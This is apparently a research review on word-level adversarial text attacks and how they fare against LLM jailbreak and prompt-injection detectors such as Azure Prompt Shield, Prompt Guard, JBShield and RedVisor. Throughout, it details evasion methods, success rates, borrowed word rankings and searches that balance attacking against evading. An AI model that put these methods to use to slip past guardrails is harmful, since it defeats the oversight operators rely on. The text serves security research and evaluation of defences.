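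Each method limits what the search may change, since replacing "dreadful" with "wonderful", for example, would reverse the meaning. These limits are rough, automatic approximations of human judgement.

The simplest constraint is a cap on edits. Alzantot and colleagues limit the share of words that may change, and misspelling methods often limit the number of changed characters. But one edit can reverse a sentence's meaning, as adding "don't" to "Send the parcel" does.

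TextFooler and BAE also check the part of speech, so that a noun replaces a noun and a verb replaces a verb. This protects the grammar more than the meaning, and the result is sometimes still ungrammatical. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler turned "A man with headphones is biking" into "A man with headphones is motorcycle".

The most ambitious constraint is sentence similarity. The algorithm takes the embeddings of the original and the altered text, u and v, and computes

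similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. The algorithm rejects any replacement that lowers the similarity below a set minimum.

The methods that use BERT especially need this kind of check because opposites fit the same contexts. For example, BERT may replace "good" with "bad" in a sentence about a restaurant's food. BAE relies on sentence similarity to catch such cases. Li and colleagues use a dictionary to remove antonyms when they attack sentiment classifiers, but they concede that some of the remaining proposals are antonyms or irrelevant words.

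It isn't clear how much meaning the similarity score captures. Jin and colleagues found in text classification experiments that the score fell almost linearly as the share of changed words rose (r² = 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit). They take this as a sign that both measures are useful. But the score may have mostly reflected how many words were changed, in which case it adds little to a cap on edits.

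In tests of BAE, the version that both replaces and inserts words got higher similarity scores than the version that only replaces them, but people found its reviews less natural and misjudged their sentiment more often. Garg and Ramakrishnan conclude that the similarity measure has shortcomings and that human evaluation is necessary.

### Do people agree that the meaning survives?

Morris and colleagues asked people whether altered reviews preserved the meaning of the originals, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and the genetic method's 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had proposed as the minimum for a valid alteration. In one failure, TextFooler changed a film's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

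The papers that introduced these methods had reported much better results. Jin and colleagues' judges gave film reviews altered by TextFooler a similarity of 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues attribute the better results to the wording of the question, because people who are asked whether two texts are "similar" tend to say yes if only a few words differ, even when those words change the meaning. Alzantot and colleagues describe the difference between their original and altered reviews as small, but their 20 volunteers rated it 2.23 on a scale from 1 ("very similar") to 4 ("very different"), which is nearer the middle of the scale than the "very similar" end.

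Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's similarity limits until people agreed, on average, that the meaning survived, and added a grammar checker. The success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on long film reviews, and by more than 75 percentage points on each of the other four text collections. The limit on similarity between individual words mattered most. When they lifted only that one, success on the long film reviews returned to 87.1%. Much of TextFooler's success had come from replacements that weren't really synonyms. Between 5% and 15% of attacks still succeeded under the stricter rules, so evasion that preserves meaning is possible, but much rarer than the headline rates imply.

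Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reach a harsher conclusion in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They showed crowd workers short text fragments with the changed word highlighted and asked whether the change preserved the meaning. TextFooler did best of the four methods tested, with 24% of its replacements scoring above 5 ("somewhat agree") on a seven-point scale. BAE had the strictest sentence-similarity limit but the worst ratings, with only 3% of its replacements scoring above 5.

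A successful attack usually changes several words. Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if every replacement is, and estimate the share of valid attacks as

P(valid attack) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) × qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words and q is the chance that one replacement is valid. If q is 24%, an attack with three replacements has only a 1.4% chance of being valid. Over all successful attacks, they estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's and 1% of BAE's were valid.

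The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate too high, because people are less likely to accept a text with several changes even if each would be acceptable alone. But some texts are probably easier to reword than others, so good replacements cluster together, which would raise the true share. The criterion is also strict, since a review can lose a detail about the soundtrack and still be clearly negative.

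Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, tested this weaker requirement, that a review keep its sentiment. Independent readers gave 93% of TextFooler's successful alterations the same sentiment as the original. Mozes and colleagues also asked 43 people to alter reviews by replacing single words. The participants could see the classifier's score and were told to preserve the meaning. They fooled the classifier on 49% of reviews, averaging about 11 queries per success, but only 58% of the reviews that fooled it kept their sentiment.

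In the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy asked 378 people to judge more than 3,000 original and altered reviews of at most 50 words. The study covered nine methods, five of which appear below. The genetic method is a faster version of Alzantot and colleagues' algorithm.

| Method | Readers gave the original sentiment | Readers suspected a computer's changes | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
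|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Genetic method | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |

Across all nine methods, readers gave 71.9% of the altered reviews their original sentiment. All of these reviews had changed the classifier's label, and there were only two possible labels, so readers agreed with the classifier on the other 28%. Some of that is ordinary disagreement, since readers also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered reviews. But for BAE, readers chose the original sentiment about as often as they would have by guessing, so many of its recorded successes were probably reviews whose sentiment had really changed and which the classifier had labelled correctly.

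The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether readers identified the sentiment correctly, though more changes made the text less clear. This is another reason to doubt that limiting the number of edits preserves the meaning.

These studies seem to disagree because Mozes and colleagues measured whether altered text kept its label, while Hauser and colleagues measured whether it kept its meaning. In TextFooler's row, readers recognised the sentiment of the altered reviews almost as often as that of unaltered ones, but their average rating for preserved meaning was about halfway up the scale.

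### Why a similar instruction may not work

Sentiment is easier to preserve than the meaning of an instruction. A reviewer usually states a negative opinion several times, so the review can lose a few words and still be negative, but one wrong word in an instruction can change the task.

Replacing "French" with "Italian" in a review of a French film would leave the sentiment untouched. In the request "Translate this letter into French", the same replacement changes only one word, keeps the part of speech and probably keeps the sentence similarity high, but it produces a letter that the recipient may not be able to read. PWWS is designed to make such replacements, swapping names for others of the same type, such as one place for another. Ren and colleagues describe this as only a slight change in meaning, but in a delivery instruction it would send the parcel to the wrong town. File names,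 dates and amounts of money have no synonyms, so an algorithm can't replace them with a word that means the same thing.

The older studies already show signs of this in tasks that depend on exact meaning, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid with a red hat is running" implies that a kid is running, but not that a girl is. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler could replace "kid" with "girl", which changes the right answer. Li and colleagues found that BERT-Attack's alterations lowered people's accuracy on such a task from 90% to 70%, but only from 91% to 85% on film reviews.

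Some of the human evidence doesn't count against an attacker who faces a guardrail. Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers suspected that 60% of the altered texts were machine-made. That would matter for a phishing email or a fake review, but an LLM may well carry out a request that looks machine-made. Morris and colleagues argue more generally that the right constraints depend on the use, and that a text doesn't need to look natural if its reader doesn't care.

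The attacker needs the altered prompt to work, but the algorithms described here never check that it does. Each stops as soon as the classifier's label changes, and its only evidence that the text still works is similarity to the original. That is enough for a film review, which only has to keep its meaning, but testing whether an altered instruction still works requires giving it to the model and reading the output.

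## How well did these algorithms work against guardrails in use?

Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, ran eight of these algorithms against six detectors that developers can place in front of an LLM. On average, altered prompt injections got past one detector 95.18% of the time and past another only 2.76% of the time. Neither figure means much on its own, because the first detector already missed most injections before anyone altered them, and the second is easy to evade in other ways.

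### The test

The six detectors were Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard, both versions of ProtectAI's injection detector, and one detector each from Nvidia and Vijil. Four are fine-tuned small BERT-like models, and Nvidia's is a random forest that works on embeddings. Azure Prompt Shield is a closed commercial service. None of the six uses an LLM as a judge, so the results don't apply to that kind of guardrail.

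Five of the eight algorithms are TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack, BAE and the genetic method of Alzantot and colleagues. The other three, DeepWordBug, TextBugger and a method by Pruthi and colleagues, misspell words. TextBugger also replaces some words with similar ones.

Hackett and colleagues ran the algorithms on 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks from two public collections and recorded the share of altered prompts that each detector classified as benign. The searches could read confidence scores from every detector except Azure's, which returns only a verdict. Hackett and colleagues assumed an attacker with no limit on queries and didn't report how many queries the searches used, so we can't tell from the study how much effort evasion took.

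### Before and after alteration

The table compares the share of unaltered prompts that each detector missed with its average evasion rate across the eight algorithms.

| Detector | Injections missed, unaltered | Injections missed, altered | Jailbreaks missed, unaltered | Jailbreaks missed, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI, version 1 | 61.7% | 95.2% | 1.3% | 24.4% |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 15.8% | 67.9% | – | – |
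| Azure Prompt Shield | 41.1% | 62.9% | 10.3% | 13.0% |
| Vijil | 0.9% | 14.8% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 2.8% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Nvidia | – | – | 12.8% | 74.0% |

A few averages in the study's text don't match the results in its appendix. For Nvidia's detector, the text gives 65.22%, but the appendix figures average 74.04%. For TextFooler on injections, the text gives 46.27%, but the appendix figures average 56.06%. The averages here are calculated from the appendix figures.

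Hackett and colleagues don't state whether a prompt that the detector had already missed counts as a success for the attack. They define the attack success rate as the rate at which a detector misclassifies altered prompts as benign, which implies that it does, and their results confirm this. ProtectAI's first version caught only 249 of the 476 injections before alteration, so its evasion rate couldn't have averaged 95%, as it did, if only newly missed prompts counted. The maximum would have been 52%. The rates also can't be shares of the caught prompts alone, because the jailbreak percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of all 78 jailbreaks.

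This matters most for Azure Prompt Shield on jailbreaks. The average evasion rate against it was 12.98%, or about 10 of 78 prompts, but it missed 8 of the 78 when they were unaltered. The most successful algorithms got 12 through, so even they added very little to what the detector already missed.

An earlier test by Mindgard, the security-testing company that employs four of the study's five authors, also found a modest effect. Mindgard's *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* counts an evasion only when Prompt Shield's verdict changes from "jailbreak" to "benign". By that measure, seven word-level algorithms cut detection by between 5.13% and 12.82%. The same algorithms cut detection by up to 58.49% against Azure's filter for harmful content such as hate speech. The difference may be partly because that filter returns a severity score, which gives a search more information than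 a verdict alone, although the two filters also do different jobs.

Nvidia's detector shows the opposite pattern from Azure's. It caught 68 of the 78 jailbreaks before the algorithms altered them, but missed about 58 on average afterwards. If those 58 include the 10 it missed originally, a typical algorithm turned about 48 of the 68 catches into misses.

### How much did the injection rates really rise?

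For injections, the comparison is only approximate because the "before" and "after" figures seem to come from different sets of prompts. The public collection's test portion had 650 malicious prompts, and Hackett and colleagues removed the jailbreaks to get their 476 injections. But the "before" percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 650, not 476. Azure's detection rate of 58.92%, for example, is 383 out of 650, and no whole number out of 476 gives that figure.

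The counts still put limits on the true rise. Azure missed 267 of the 650 prompts. If all 174 of the removed prompts were among those misses, it missed 93 of the remaining 476, or 20%. If none were, it missed 267 of the 476, or 56%. Its average evasion rate after alteration was 63%, so alteration added between 7 and 43 percentage points. The same calculation gives a rise of 11 to 47 points for ProtectAI's first version and 46 to 68 points for its second.

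The strongest evidence that the algorithms work on injections comes from the second version of ProtectAI's detector, which missed 16% of unaltered injections but about two-thirds of altered ones. The first version missed 95% of altered injections, but it already missed 62% of them before they were altered.

Azure's rise is probably nearer the bottom of its range. All eight algorithms evaded it at almost the same rate on injections, from 61% to 65%, whereas their rates against Vijil's detector ranged from 1% to 32%. If the algorithms had been finding real weaknesses in Azure's classifier, the better ones should have had clearly higher rates. Similar rates would be expected from searches that receive only verdicts, because they have little to guide them.

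Some of the "injections" may also not be injections. One published example only asks for a fake news article. It doesn't try to override anyone's instructions, and nothing suggests that an outsider hid it in a document. The definition Meta later adopted for its second Prompt Guard covers only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, so this request would be benign under it. Some of the baseline misses may therefore reflect a disagreement about what the detector should catch.

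### Which algorithms did best?

Averages across eight algorithms understate the threat from an attacker who tries all of them. Vijil's detector missed 4% of jailbreaks altered with Pruthi and colleagues' method but 74% of those altered with TextFooler. The best algorithm got 28% of jailbreaks past Meta's detector and 96% past Nvidia's. BERT-Attack got every injection past the first version of ProtectAI's detector and 88% past the second.

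No algorithm worked best in every case. TextFooler had the highest average success rate on jailbreaks, at 47%, with TextBugger just behind. BERT-Attack had the highest on injections, at 58%, but only 24% on jailbreaks. DeepWordBug, which only misspells words, was the most effective against Nvidia's detector but one of the weaker ones on injections against Vijil's. An attacker who doesn't know which detector they face would have trouble choosing the right algorithm.

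Hackett and colleagues suggest that BERT-Attack and BAE did worse on jailbreaks because jailbreak prompts are longer and more complex, so changing single words has less effect. This can explain only part of the pattern. ProtectAI's first version and Azure's detector were harder to evade with jailbreaks than with injections, but Meta's and Vijil's were easier. The average success rate against Meta's detector rose from 2.8% on injections to 12.7% on jailbreaks, and against Vijil's from 14.8% to 35.6%. Each detector's training probably matters at least as much as prompt length.

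### Why Meta's detector looked so strong

Prompt Guard caught every unaltered jailbreak and all but one of the unaltered injections, and the word-level algorithms rarely got past it. Hackett and colleagues tested only malicious prompts and report no false positive rates, so a detector that flagged nearly everything would have done just as well.

Other evidence suggests that Prompt Guard flagged too much. In Galinkin and Sablotny's test, it blocked nearly a fifth of harmless prompts. According to the model card for its successor, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the first version caught only 21.2% of attacks in Meta's English benchmark with the threshold set to allow 1% false positives. An operator who raised the threshold to block fewer harmless prompts would have had a much weaker detector than the one in the study.

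Hackett and colleagues also merged Prompt Guard's two attack labels, "jailbreak" and "injection", into one, so an altered prompt had to avoid both to count as an evasion. Meta dropped the injection label from the second version of Prompt Guard because it found the category "too broad to be useful".

Prompt Guard was easier to evade than the low rates for these eight algorithms suggest. When *SelfGrader* compared guardrails under adaptive attacks, 93% of the jailbreaks from an attack called TAP got past Prompt Guard, whereas the word-level algorithms averaged 12.66% on jailbreaks. TAP generates new prompts using feedback from the model and the guardrail, so it isn't confined to replacing words one at a time. *SelfGrader* proposes a competing detector, so its comparison may be biased against Prompt Guard, but the gap between the two rates is large.

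Much cruder changes also worked. Hackett and colleagues tested twelve ways of altering the characters in a prompt, without any search for influential words, and one of them got every prompt past all six detectors. On injections, character changes evaded Prompt Guard 70.44% of the time on average, compared with 2.76% for the word-level algorithms. They averaged 71.98% against Azure's detector and 87.95% against Vijil's. The exception was ProtectAI's second version, against which character changes averaged 20.26% and word-level changes 67.87%. It caught every injection altered by five of the character changes, including injections it had missed in their original form, perhaps because the altered text looked so odd. A defender therefore can't assume that a detector that resists one kind of change will resist the other.

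### Borrowing a word ranking from another detector

Azure's detector doesn't return scores, but ProtectAI's does, and anyone can download it. Hackett and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use ProtectAI's detector to help evade Azure's. They had each algorithm rank the words of a prompt by their influence on the second version of ProtectAI's detector, then altered the words in that order and checked the results against Azure's. Only the ranking transferred, so the attacker still had to query Azure's detector to find out whether a change had worked.

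The study reports the results as percentages, with the gain expressed relative to the earlier rate. Converted into numbers of prompts, they look like this:

| Algorithm | Jailbreaks past Azure, of 78 | With borrowed ranking | Injections past Azure, of 476 | With borrowed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 9 | 10 | 300 | 338 |
| BERT-Attack | 9 | 11 | 311 | 348 |
| DeepWordBug | 12 | 14 | 303 | 321 |
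| Genetic method | 10 | 10 | 295 | 343 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' method | 11 | 9 | 296 | 293 |
| PWWS | 12 | 15 | 292 | 341 |
| TextBugger | 9 | 12 | 333 | 337 |
| TextFooler | 9 | 10 | 300 | 343 |

TextBugger had the largest gain on jailbreaks, 33%, which is a rise from 9 prompts to 12. With the borrowed ranking, each algorithm got about one more jailbreak past Azure on average. Hackett and colleagues report no repeated runs, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

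ProtectAI's second version is also an odd choice for this test. It wasn't built to detect jailbreaks, so there is little reason to expect it to identify the words that make a jailbreak look malicious.

The gains on injections are more convincing. Seven of the eight algorithms improved, and the average rise was about 29 prompts, or 6 percentage points. TextBugger's small gain may be due to an error in the table, which lists its original evasion rate as 69.96%, while the appendix lists 62.82%. With the appendix figure, its gain would be 38 prompts, about the same as for BAE and BERT-Attack.

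A word ranking from an open detector can help somewhat against a closed one. It is unclear how far this generalises, because the test involved only one pair of detectors. Hackett and colleagues acknowledge that Azure was their only closed target and that they don't know why the ranking transfers. Two detectors trained on similar attacks might rely on the same words to recognise an attack, which would make a ranking from one useful against the other. A detector with unusual training data might be less vulnerable.

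### Did the altered prompts still work?

Hackett and colleagues state in their abstract that the methods evade detection "while maintaining adversarial utility", meaning the altered prompts still do what the attacker wants. They present no measurements to support this. They placed the detectors in front of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but the evasion rates measure only whether the detectors flagged the prompts. They say they evaluated whether altered prompts still worked but give no results, and they write in their limitations section that "more rigorous quantitative analyses are needed".

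The published examples give some reason for doubt. Eight of them come from the word-level algorithms, and in two of those, both produced by BERT-Attack, the alteration defeats the purpose of the prompt. One changed a request to a health chatbot for "sensitive" information about a patient into a request for "specific" information, which the chatbot could satisfy with the time of the patient's next appointment. The other changed an instruction to "disregard" safety rules into an instruction to "regard" them.

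A third example is merely clumsy. PWWS changed "disregard" to "cut" and "demand" to "postulate", and the model might or might not interpret the sentence correctly. The other five probably kept their meaning. For example, one replaced "laws" with "legislation", and another dropped the first letter of "fake".

Eight examples are too few to show how often the meaning survives. But the authors chose them to illustrate successful evasion, so failures to preserve it are unlikely to be rare. The "regard" example came from the transfer test, where it counted as a prompt that the borrowed ranking helped get past Azure. Azure's detector blocked the original and passed the altered version. Both decisions were arguably right because the meaning had changed, as it had in the film reviews that classifiers correctly relabelled after their sentiment changed.

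Peter Garraghan, a co-author and Mindgard's chief executive, defended the stronger claim in a Help Net Security interview, *Why security teams cannot rely solely on AI guardrails*. He said that prompts disguised by character tricks or adversarial changes can pass the classifier and "still be parsed and executed as intended by the LLM". This is more plausible for misspellings than for replaced words. If "specific" replaces "sensitive", the model can't recover the original word, because nothing in the new prompt indicates that it was changed.

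In the same interview, Garraghan recommended testing guardrails together with the actual LLM and application, which would be the right way to check the claim about utility. Until someone tests these prompts that way, the study's evasion rates are best read as upper limits on how often these attacks would have succeeded.

### Disclosure and later changes

Hackett and colleagues told all five vendors about the weaknesses before publishing, and all five agreed to publication. They contacted Meta, Nvidia, ProtectAI and Vijil in March 2025. Meta closed its case after two days, and Nvidia was the last to finish, on 3 April. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* went online on 15 April.

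Microsoft had known about the problem for longer. The study dates the first contact about Azure Prompt Shield to March 2024, but according to Mindgard, the March report concerned Azure's harmful-content filter, and the Prompt Shield report followed on 6 June. Mindgard's *Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield Guardrail Evasion* (2024) also gives the June date. Microsoft rated the issue as moderately severe and said it was working on fixes. Mindgard reported that Microsoft had deployed stronger mitigations by October 2024. The study doesn't date its Azure tests, so it isn't clear whether its figures describe the service before or after those changes.

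Microsoft has since added Spotlighting to Prompt Shield. The feature, announced in 2025, distinguishes trusted from untrusted input to help detect injections in documents, emails and web pages. Microsoft also uses defences that don't depend on a classifier, such as blocking known methods of sending data out of the system (Microsoft, 2025). These could limit the damage when an altered injection gets past the detector.

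Meta has replaced the detector and now tells developers to move to Llama Prompt Guard 2. The new version breaks text into tokens in a way meant to resist tricks such as inserted spaces. On Meta's own English benchmark, the larger of its two models caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, up from 21.2% for the first version. Meta attributes most of this gain to a new training objective that discourages overconfident scores on harmless text.

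Meta also compared detectors in AgentDojo, a test environment for LLM agents, at settings that reduced the agents' usefulness by 3%. The larger new model prevented 81.2% of attacks, the first Prompt Guard 67.6% and a ProtectAI detector 22.2%. Meta doesn't link any of the changes to the study, and it still lists adaptive attacks as a limitation. Neither comparison uses the eight word-level algorithms, so they don't show whether the new detector would resist TextFooler better than the old one.

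## Does a prompt built to pass the detector still do its job?

Hackett and colleagues found that altered prompts often pass a detector, but they didn't show that the prompts still work. Other teams have tested evasive prompts on the model as well. In some tests almost none of the prompts achieved the attacker's goal, while in others nearly all attacks succeeded with the detector in place. Much of the difference comes from what the attacker's search is scored on. Searches scored only on evasion tend to find prompts that don't work, but those scored on whether the whole attack succeeds often find prompts that evade the detector and still work.

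### Two aims in one search

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, put both aims into one formula. They adapt GCG, which adds a string of tokens to the end of a request and keeps changing it. To a person, the string usually looks like nonsense. The search tries to reduce a "loss", a number that gets smaller as the prompt gets closer to what the attacker wants:

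total loss = (1 − λ) × attack loss + λ × evasion loss

The attack loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model begins its answer with a set phrase of agreement. This loss is about 0.1 when p is 90% and 4.6 when p is 1%. The evasion loss depends on the detector and falls as the detector scores the prompt as more harmless. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1.

When λ is 0, the search scores prompts only on whether the model complies. Zhang and colleagues note that prompts found this way produce unusual activity inside the model, which makes them easy to detect. Setting λ to 1 bases the score entirely on evading the detector. If the search could change the whole prompt, it might then produce a polite greeting, which would pass any reasonable detector but be useless to the attacker.

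Suppose a search has three candidate prompts:

| Candidate | Attack loss | Evasion loss | Total at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The search picks A when λ is 0, B when λ is 1 and C when the weights are equal. C is a compromise that may be too weak to do its job and too suspicious to pass the detector. But if there were a candidate with a loss of 0.2 on both aims, no other candidate would beat it at any weight, and the attacker would give up nothing. So whether the aims conflict depends on which prompts exist and which of them the search can find.

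### Evading JBShield

JBShield is a detector that reads two signals from a model's internal activity. Its "toxic" signal separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and its "jailbreak" signal separates jailbreak prompts from the same harmful requests asked plainly. JBShield flags a prompt only if both signals exceed their thresholds, so an attacker needs to push only one below its threshold. The JBShield paper reports a 0% success rate for an adaptive version of the GCG attack on Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta.

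In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) attacked JBShield again on the same model, with full access to the model and the detector. They ran several searches on 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if JBShield passed the prompt and an automated judge rated the model's answer unsafe.

| What the search tried to do | Requests for which it produced a prompt | Successful attacks |
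|---|---|---|
| Weaken the model's refusals | 98 | 6 |
| Lower the jailbreak signal | 100 | 0 |
| Lower the toxic signal | 94 | 47 |
| Weaken refusals and lower the toxic signal | 88 | 47 |

The search lowered the jailbreak signal enough to get all 100 prompts past JBShield, typically within a few steps, but none of them produced a harmful answer.

This is weaker evidence of a conflict than it seems. The search stopped as soon as JBShield passed the prompt, and it didn't reward prompts for getting the model to comply. A harmful request asked plainly should also have a weak jailbreak signal, and the model would normally refuse it. The search may have just produced the equivalent of a plain request, in which case there was no working attack for evasion to ruin.

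When the search lowered only the toxic signal, half of the prompts that evaded JBShield failed to draw a harmful answer. Still, 47 succeeded, which is a lot for a search that did not optimise for compliance. Perhaps the toxic signal overlaps with whatever the model uses to recognise requests it should refuse, so lowering it also weakened refusals.

Derya and Sunar conclude that an attacker has to both weaken refusals and lower the toxic signal. The search that only weakened refusals supports this, since JBShield flagged 91 of its 98 prompts. The combined search is weaker evidence. They report a success rate of 53.4% for it, compared with 50% for lowering the toxic signal alone, but these are percentages of the prompts each search produced. Each search succeeded on 47 of the 100 requests, so trying to weaken refusals as well did not increase the number of successes.

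### Evading RedVisor

*RedVisor* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against prompt injections that adds a small module to an LLM. The module first writes an analysis of the incoming text, quoting any injected passage and explaining why it is suspicious. The LLM then answers the user with this analysis in its context.

Liu and colleagues tested the two extremes of the formula above. The first attack optimised an added string to make the LLM obey the injection, without trying to evade RedVisor. It succeeded 68% of the time on an unprotected Llama-3-8B and 0% with RedVisor. The second attack optimised the string only to make RedVisor report no injection. The table compares this second attack with the average of five ordinary kinds of injection.

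| Model | Location score, ordinary injections | Location score, optimised | Injections that worked, ordinary | Injections that worked, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 3% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.91 | 0.80 | 4% | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 3% | 4% |

The location score measures the overlap in wording between the passages RedVisor marked as injected and the passages that were injected, with 1 for a perfect match. It isn't a detection rate, so a fall from 0.94 to 0.82 doesn't mean that RedVisor missed 12% more injections. An injection counted as successful if the LLM printed the exact text specified in the injection.

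The optimised attack made RedVisor less accurate, but at most 7% of the attack's injections worked. Liu and colleagues infer that the changes needed for evasion left the injections "often too garbled" to work.

The results from Liu and colleagues don't establish that the injections became less effective in themselves. With a location score above 0.8, RedVisor was still finding most of the injected text, so the LLM usually still received a warning. That warning alone could explain the low success rate, which in any case rose slightly. The search also added a string to the injection rather than rewriting it, so the original instruction should have stayed readable. Checking whether the injections had weakened would have required running the same texts on an LLM without RedVisor, and Liu and colleagues report no such test.

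### When the search pursues both aims

Zhang and colleagues used the combined formula against four published detectors that monitor a model's internal signals. On Vicuna-7B, the detectors caught almost none of the attack prompts, and 81% to 92% of the prompts still jailbroke the model. On Llama-2-7B, the detectors caught 0% to 28% of the prompts, and 57% to 81% of the prompts jailbroke the model.

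To estimate the joint success rate, Zhang and colleagues multiply two figures:

joint success rate = jailbreak rate × (1 − detection rate)

The average across the four detectors was 60% on Llama 2 and 88% on Vicuna. If the detection rate covers all attack prompts, this calculation is correct only when the detector catches working and failed prompts equally often. That would not hold if getting past the detector made a prompt less likely to work, because the prompts that passed would tend to be the ones that no longer worked. This hardly matters on Vicuna, where nearly all the prompts passed.

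It matters more for the detector that Zhang and colleagues propose. An LLM processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, the detector ranks 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious, by how similar the LLM's internal activity on each is to its activity on the new prompt. It records how high the nearest harmless ones rank and flags the new prompt if these ranks change from layer to layer in an unusual way. An attacker can't compute gradients for ranks, so the search has to optimise a stand-in for the detection score. With the stand-in that Zhang and colleagues consider strongest, the estimated joint success rate was 17% on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna.

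The trade-off between evading the detector and jailbreaking the model is clearest with a different stand-in. As the weight on evasion went from little to most of the total, the share of prompts the detector caught fell from 80% to 29%, but the share that jailbroke Llama 2 also fell, from 62% to 21%. By the formula, the joint success rate rose only from 12% to 15%. The true rate at the higher weight could be anywhere from 0% to 21%, depending on how many of the prompts that evaded the detector also jailbroke the model.

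Derya and Sunar also built their own detector. It measures a pattern linked to refusal at several points inside the model and flags prompts whose profile resembles neither ordinary harmless requests nor ordinary harmful ones. They then attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and took 13 times as many steps as their attack on JBShield. The model complied with about 95% of requests, so the difficulty was evading the detector. Every prompt that evaded it also got the model to comply.

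The paper attributes the low success rate of 7% to weakening refusals and imitating a harmless prompt moving the model's internal activity in opposite directions. Its formulas and plots don't fit this explanation. As printed, the part of the formula that should weaken refusals pushes the activity towards the region where the plots place harmless prompts. Both aims would then move the activity in the same direction, at least at that layer, and the success rate may be low because the search is difficult rather than because the aims are incompatible.

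The new detector also did much worse against fluent text. It caught only 29 of 50 prompts made with PAIR, a method in which an LLM keeps rewriting a jailbreak in natural language, even though nobody had adapted those prompts to the detector. Derya and Sunar don't report how many of the missed prompts worked. Still, the detector may be hard to evade mainly for attacks that add strings of tokens.

### Attacks in ordinary language

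Nasr and colleagues tested detectors by having an LLM write whole passages of text, then write new versions based on how the target system and its detector had responded to earlier attempts. They ran the tests in AgentDojo, where an agent works for a user with tools such as email and reads material that an outsider has tampered with. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the outsider's task, so every successful attack had also passed the detector.

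The four detectors tested were Meta's Prompt Guard, ProtectAI's detector, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small fine-tuned classifiers, and Model Armor is a closed commercial product. The table gives success rates for AgentDojo's standard fixed attack and the adaptive search, with each of two models from 2025 as the agent.

| Detector | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
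|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |

(The ProtectAI figures leave out some tasks that the outsider couldn't have completed, because the detector mistook the data to be stolen for an attack and removed it. This may be why its result with GPT-5 Mini is higher than the result with no detector.)

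With Gemini, three of the detectors stopped at most a tenth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. PIGuard had a larger effect, stopping 29% with Gemini and cutting the success rate with GPT-5 Mini by about a third. Evading a detector took little extra effort. With Gemini, the median successful search took 13 queries without a detector and between 21 and 46 with one.

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest in which more than 500 people could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but didn't know whether a detector was present. They still produced hundreds of successful attacks against the detectors. On one task, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash worked with Prompt Guard in place, compared with 9.3% without a detector. A detector can't make an attack easier, so the gap must come from differences in the contestants and their submissions, but these results show no sign that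 Prompt Guard held the contestants back.

Nasr and colleagues also attacked Data Sentinel, which gives an LLM a secret key and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the text that follows. If the LLM fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably hijacked it, and the system flags the text. The test used two harmless tasks, judging the sentiment of a text and recognising spam. The user asked for one of them, and the attacker had to make the model do the other.

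This search did add the two aims together, much as in the formula. Its first attempts failed, but after some training it began to find texts that partly worked and quickly improved them. It eventually bypassed Data Sentinel in every case, and the model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The test was fairly easy for the attacker, though, because sorting texts by sentiment is a lot like sorting them into spam and normal messages. An injection with an unrelated task might be harder to hide.

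### Why ordinary instructions get through

Nasr and colleagues report that many of the successful texts were neither obviously harmful nor clearly meant to override the user. They read like routine instructions in business correspondence.

A courier's email might ask the recipient to confirm a delivery by writing to a certain address. The request is harmless if the address belongs to the courier, but an attack if it belongs to a thief. A detector that reads only the email has to pass both versions or block both, and blocking both would stop a great deal of legitimate mail. Neither version would count as malicious under Meta's current definition, because neither tries to override earlier instructions.

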